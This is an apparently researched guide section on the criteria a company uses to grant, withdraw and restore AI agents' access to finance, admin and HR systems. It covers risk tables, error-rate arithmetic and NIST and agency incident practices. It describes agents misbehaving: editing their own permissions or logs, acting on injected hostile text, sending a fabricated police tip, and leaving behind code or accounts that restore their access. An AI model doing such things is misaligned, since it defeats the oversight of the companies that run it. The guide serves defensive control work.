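The law leaves most of this decision to companies, so a company needs its own criteria for closing a system to agents and reopening it. Seven criteria recur in guidance and research: whether anyone can reverse the action, how much damage the agent could do, how sensitive the data is, whether the agent reads outside text, whether it can change permissions or logs, how soon someone would notice a mistake, and who is accountable for the result.

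The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. They don't say how to weigh these three factors against each other. Some of the seven criteria should each be enough to rule out access, while a company can offset problems with the others by setting tighter limits.

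### Criteria that can rule out access

A company should not give an agent the power to change permissions, approval rules or logs, however good the agent's record is, because an agent with that power could undo every other limit. The six agencies would hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The criterion also covers an agent that approves other agents' access, as in Parisel's theory.

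A company should also keep an agent out of a system if no named person answers for the agent. The agencies advise companies to assign responsibility for errors and to define in their policies who owns the risk. Surapani and colleagues argue that a company should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that the action stayed within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably do all three. Naming someone is easy, but that person needs the authority to switch the agent off and enough time to notice when they should.

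An agent shouldn't act alone when its action can't be undone and the loss could be more than the company can bear. Irreversibility by itself shouldn't rule out access, since even a routine email can't be recalled. A company can estimate the possible loss with David C's exercise of imagining an attacker with direct access to all the agent's tools. Parisel's distance measure is less suitable because it shows how far an agent's reach extends across a company, and he says it doesn't measure severity. He leaves the acceptable level to whoever owns the security policy, and recommends recording the chosen value and the reasons for it.

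Nor can a company call a loss bearable if it would fall on its employees.

### Criteria that a company can trade off

A company can offset the risk of an agent reading outside text by giving it weaker tools. Meta's Rule of Two does this by limiting which properties an agent can combine. Surapani and colleagues propose checking, before each action, whether the agent has the authority to take it and whether the text that prompted it should be allowed to invoke that authority. A supplier's email can reasonably prompt an agent to look up a purchase order, but not to change an account number.

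The company can also reduce the sensitivity of the data to some extent, although the six agencies advise using agents only for non-sensitive tasks. It can let an agent see one record instead of thousands, or give it a total instead of any records.

Time to detection matters because losses accumulate until someone notices. TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists several long delays. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, and OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach was 84 days. These are AI developers' worst cases, so they don't show how long a finance department would take, but they show a company shouldn't assume it will notice within a week.

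A company can offset slow detection with a lower spending limit. The earlier limit of $50,000 a day capped the loss at $150,000 because the finance department noticed within three days. If detection took 84 days, the agent could lose $4.2 million, and the company would have to lower the limit to about $1,800 a day to keep the same cap.

### Twelve actions

The access levels in this table are this reference's own application of the criteria, not official guidance. Each is the highest level that seems reasonable for a company with good controls.

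| System | Action | Highest level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Read the ledger | Read-only | Staff can correct a misleading report. The agent should have no tool for sending data out, because payment descriptions may contain hostile text. |
| Finance | Post an invoice under $500 that matches a purchase order | Acting alone | An accountant can reverse the entry before payment, and the limit keeps any loss small. |
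| Finance | Change a supplier's bank details | Read-only | The agent can report a mismatch. A clerk should phone the supplier for the right number, and a draft might tempt them to copy the wrong one. |
| Finance | Release a payment to an account on file | Acting after approval | The company may never get the money back. |
| Administrative console | Read security alerts | Read-only | The agent can find urgent alerts without changing anything. |
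| Administrative console | Disconnect one laptop during a suspected attack | Acting alone | Staff can reconnect the laptop, and waiting could let malware spread. |
| Administrative console | Reset an ordinary employee's password | Acting after approval | Someone has to check who is asking, because nobody can undo what an impostor reads. |
| Administrative console | Grant an administrator role | None | The new administrator could remove every other limit. |
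| Administrative console | Delete logs | None | The company needs the logs to find the agent's errors. A scheduled program can delete old ones. |
| HR | Answer an employee's question from their own record | Read-only | A leak would expose one record, provided the platform hides everyone else's. |
| HR | Read the whole payroll | None | A leak would harm every employee permanently. Ordinary code can supply totals. |
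| HR | Dismiss an employee | None | The employee bears most of the harm, and the law often requires a person to decide. |

Some of these levels are debatable. The six agencies, for instance, would let a person approve the deletion of logs. A company that wants an agent to prepare its monthly pay run can't forbid the agent to read payroll data. It could limit the agent to one department at a time and remove its tools for sending data, but it would still have to accept some risk of a leak.

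The table lists one action in the administrative console that an agent may take alone and two that it should never take, so a single rule for the whole console wouldn't fit. But if the software can't separate the permitted actions from the forbidden ones, the company should close the whole system until the supplier adds a role with narrower permissions.

### The break-even rate for unreviewed invoices

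In the table, an agent may post small invoices on its own because the company can gather enough evidence to justify it. Gathering enough evidence quickly becomes impractical for larger sums.

The invented firm from the earlier example handles 2,000 invoices a month, and leaving 1,600 of them unreviewed saves about 27 hours. At $60 an hour, which covers overheads as well as wages, this is worth $1,600 a month, or $1 per invoice. Suppose the firm pays whatever the agent posts, and a bad payment loses $5,000. If *p* is the additional chance of a bad payment on each unreviewed invoice, autonomy is worthwhile only when

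*p* × $5,000 < $1

so *p* must be below 1 in 5,000. At that rate, the firm would make one extra bad payment about every three months, and the loss would cancel the savings. The true limit is a little stricter, because the firm also pays to run the agent.

To find out whether the agent is good enough, the firm could have a clerk keep checking every invoice and count the errors. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 5,000, the firm would need about 15,000 invoices without an error. This figure comes from the earlier rule of thumb for tests without a failure, which gives the number of trials needed as 3 divided by the rate.

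| Loss from one bad payment | Break-even rate | Clean invoices needed | Time at 1,600 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 500 | 1,500 | Under a month |
| $5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 9 months |
| $18,400 | 1 in 18,400 | 55,000 | Almost 3 years |
| $400,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1.2 million | More than 62 years |

During the trial, the firm also gives up $1 for every invoice it continues to check, so a trial of 15,000 invoices costs $15,000, three times the loss from one bad payment. The ratio is the same in every row because a larger loss requires a proportionally longer trial. A firm may be willing to give up $1,500 to show that $500 errors are rare enough, but not $1.2 million to show the same for $400,000 errors.

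### What a clean trial can miss

The 15,000 invoices are enough only if the clerk catches every bad payment. If the clerk catches only half, the firm needs 30,000 to support the same rate.

It also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the 15,000 invoices come from 200 suppliers, each with its own layout, and the agent either always reads a layout correctly or always misreads it. The firm has then tested only 200 different cases. If the agent misreads none of them, the highest plausible chance that it will misread a similar new supplier's invoices is 3 divided by 200, or 1.5%. The firm should keep checking new suppliers' invoices even after a perfect trial.

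The test may also reject a good agent. An agent that averages one bad payment per 15,000 invoices has an error rate a third of the break-even rate, but only a 37% chance of completing the trial without a bad payment. A firm that wants to allow for one failure should plan from the start to check about 23,700 invoices.

Testing the agent on past invoices in a copy of the finance system would be faster and cheaper than supervised use, since the firm already knows how those invoices should have been posted. But old invoices won't contain new frauds, so the firm would still need a period of supervised use.

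### Why rare large losses defeat the average

An average can hide the loss that matters most. If 99 out of 100 bad payments lose $5,000 each and the other loses $400,000, the average loss is $8,950 and the break-even rate is 1 in 8,950.

An agent with this error rate would cause a $400,000 loss about once every 895,000 invoices, or once every 47 years. The firm's records would probably contain only $5,000 losses, so the firm would accept an error rate of 1 in 5,000, which is almost 80% too high.

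Even if the firm knew the true average, it might not survive a bad year. A $400,000 loss would wipe out 250 months of savings. A large company could spread such losses over many departments and years, but a small one might run out of cash.

A limit outside the agent's control avoids this problem. If the payment system refuses any payment above $5,000 and caps the daily total, the firm no longer has to show that a $400,000 error is rare. This holds only if someone stops the agent before smaller losses add up to the same amount.

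### "Mature controls" as observable conditions

The six agencies don't define maturity, but an appendix to their guidance lists prerequisites for using agents at all. Most are ordinary security practices that a company can check without knowing how often hostile text fools the model. The table pairs six of the prerequisites with suggested tests, which don't come from the agencies.

| Prerequisite in the appendix | A test that the company can run |
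|---|---|
| Permissions cover only the exact resources, operations and times needed. | Staff use the agent's account to try to open a record outside its task, and the system refuses. |
| Credentials expire when the job is complete. | Staff try yesterday's credential, and the system rejects it. |
| Extra permissions for part of a task end immediately afterwards. | Staff repeat the privileged action once that part is finished, and it fails. |
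| The software checks that messages are genuine and recent. | Staff resend an old payment request, and the system rejects it. |
| The owner understands every component and accepts its risks. | The named person lists each tool and what it can change, and the list matches the live settings. |
| The company regularly tests its response plans and teams. | Staff plant a false payment without warning the finance department, which finds it and stops the agent within the planned time. |

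The body of the guidance adds two more conditions. The first is that the system should check an agent's permissions on every request. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an organisation checks them only when its customer support agent starts up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component from another supplier, and the agent keeps using its old permissions. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Staff could test for this weakness by withdrawing a permission halfway through a task and confirming that the next request fails.

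The second is a registry of approved agents, with access denied to any agent or key that isn't in it. The agencies recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are running. This would also help a company find agents that employees had connected without permission.

Passing these tests is necessary, but the appendix doesn't suggest it is enough to justify high-risk work. The appendix sets no pass marks, and the agencies' limit to low-risk tasks also applies to companies that meet the prerequisites. A company that wants to give agents riskier work has to combine the tests with its own limit on losses.

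### Standards under development

The US standards institute NIST has several relevant projects, most of them unfinished. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agents' security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. Booth and colleagues published a paper on agent identity the same month, and it drew more than 600 responses.

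In October, NIST used those responses to write the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. Software should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions, and record its actions where the agent can't alter them. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products.

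In an August post on identity practices that cause security problems for agents, NIST also questioned how much protection human approval provides. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* (roughly, "The myth of the human in the loop as a cure-all collapses: how NIST says AI agents should be run"), NIST warned that people who receive frequent requests may approve them by reflex. NIST describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the system stops the agent if it departs from the plan. A company that adopted this would need to test both whether the system stops the agent and how carefully people read the plans.

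NIST also proposes to adapt its general catalogue of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute plans to update its guidance on responding to incidents and to examine how logging should change. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can respond, which is a good reason to automate some responses.

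OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, maintains a list of the ten main risks for applications that use agents. The six agencies recommend using its work to identify threats. In its guidance on agents, OWASP also calls for three controls that a company can test: checking each tool use before it happens, limiting how often an agent can use tools, and detecting attempts to get around the agent's permissions.

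These projects will make controls easier to buy and compare. But a published standard doesn't show that a company has configured its own software correctly, so the company should base its decision to reopen a system on its own test results, regardless of whether NIST's practice guide has been published.

### When to close access again

A company should decide in advance what would make it withdraw an agent's access. Some events should do so immediately:

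- The agent tries to change its own permissions or the logs.
- An expired credential still works.
- Part of the log is missing.
- The finance department fails to find a planted payment within the planned time.
- The named person leaves and nobody replaces them.

Ordinary errors need a numerical threshold. At the break-even rate of 1 in 5,000, the invented firm's agent would make an average of 0.32 bad payments a month. If errors are independent, 27% of months would have at least one bad payment, but only about 4% would have two or more. An agent with a tenth of that error rate would make two or more in a month only about once in 2,000 months. The firm could therefore investigate after one bad payment and restore approval for every invoice after two in a month. If both errors came from the same misread layout, it might need to restore approval only for that supplier.

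The company should also pause an agent's access when the agent gets a new model, a new tool or an updated connector, because its record may no longer predict how it will behave. The company can then rerun its tests and, if the agent passes, restore access without a full investigation.

NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents with agents on 16 October. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but may also apply to companies that use them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's controls. Their term "near miss" covers events that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. A company can likewise treat an agent's blocked attempt to edit a supplier's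 bank details as a near miss, because the attempt shows that the company's safety depends on the block.

The agencies' definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because it treats them as instructed by the attacker. TechRadar's contributor calls this a blind spot. The distinction makes sense for studying why agents misbehave, and ordinary procedures for cyber attacks may cover the excluded cases. But a company should close access in either case, since it loses the money whether an attacker or the agent initiated the payment.

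Revoking an agent's key won't remove accounts or processes the agent created, or code that restores its access later. Under the ten practices, organisations should identify and restrict what an agent could leave behind before it starts work, which also gives staff a list to check when they shut it down.

### Tests for reopening

The ten practices call for staff to confirm containment before agents resume work, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports. National Law Review adds that leaders should authorise a restart only when they are satisfied after a structured risk assessment. Satisfaction is a weak test by itself, because a manager under pressure to clear a backlog may be easily satisfied. A company could require five things before it restores an agent's access:

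1. Staff have revoked the old credentials and removed any accounts, processes or code that the agent left behind.
2. They can explain the failure from records that the agent could not edit.
3. They have reproduced the failure in a copy of the system and shown that the fix prevents it.
4. The finance, IT or HR department has found a newly planted error within the planned time.
5. A named person has accepted the largest remaining loss in writing and set a date for the next review.

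The agent should return at a lower level of access than before. If the company has changed the agent to fix the problem, the count of clean trials should also restart from zero for the tasks that the change affects. Even if the agent posted 14,000 invoices correctly before the fix, that record can't rule out a new fault introduced by the fix.

If staff can't explain the failure, the company should keep the affected action closed, but it may be able to restore others. For example, an agent that released an unexplained payment could go back to reporting mismatches, as long as it no longer has any credential that can move money.

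A system that has never been open to agents needs a review date as well. The company should record who decided to exclude agents, which conditions the system fails, and when someone will test it again. Once the system meets those conditions, the person responsible should either open it at the lowest useful level of access or write down a new reason for keeping it closed.
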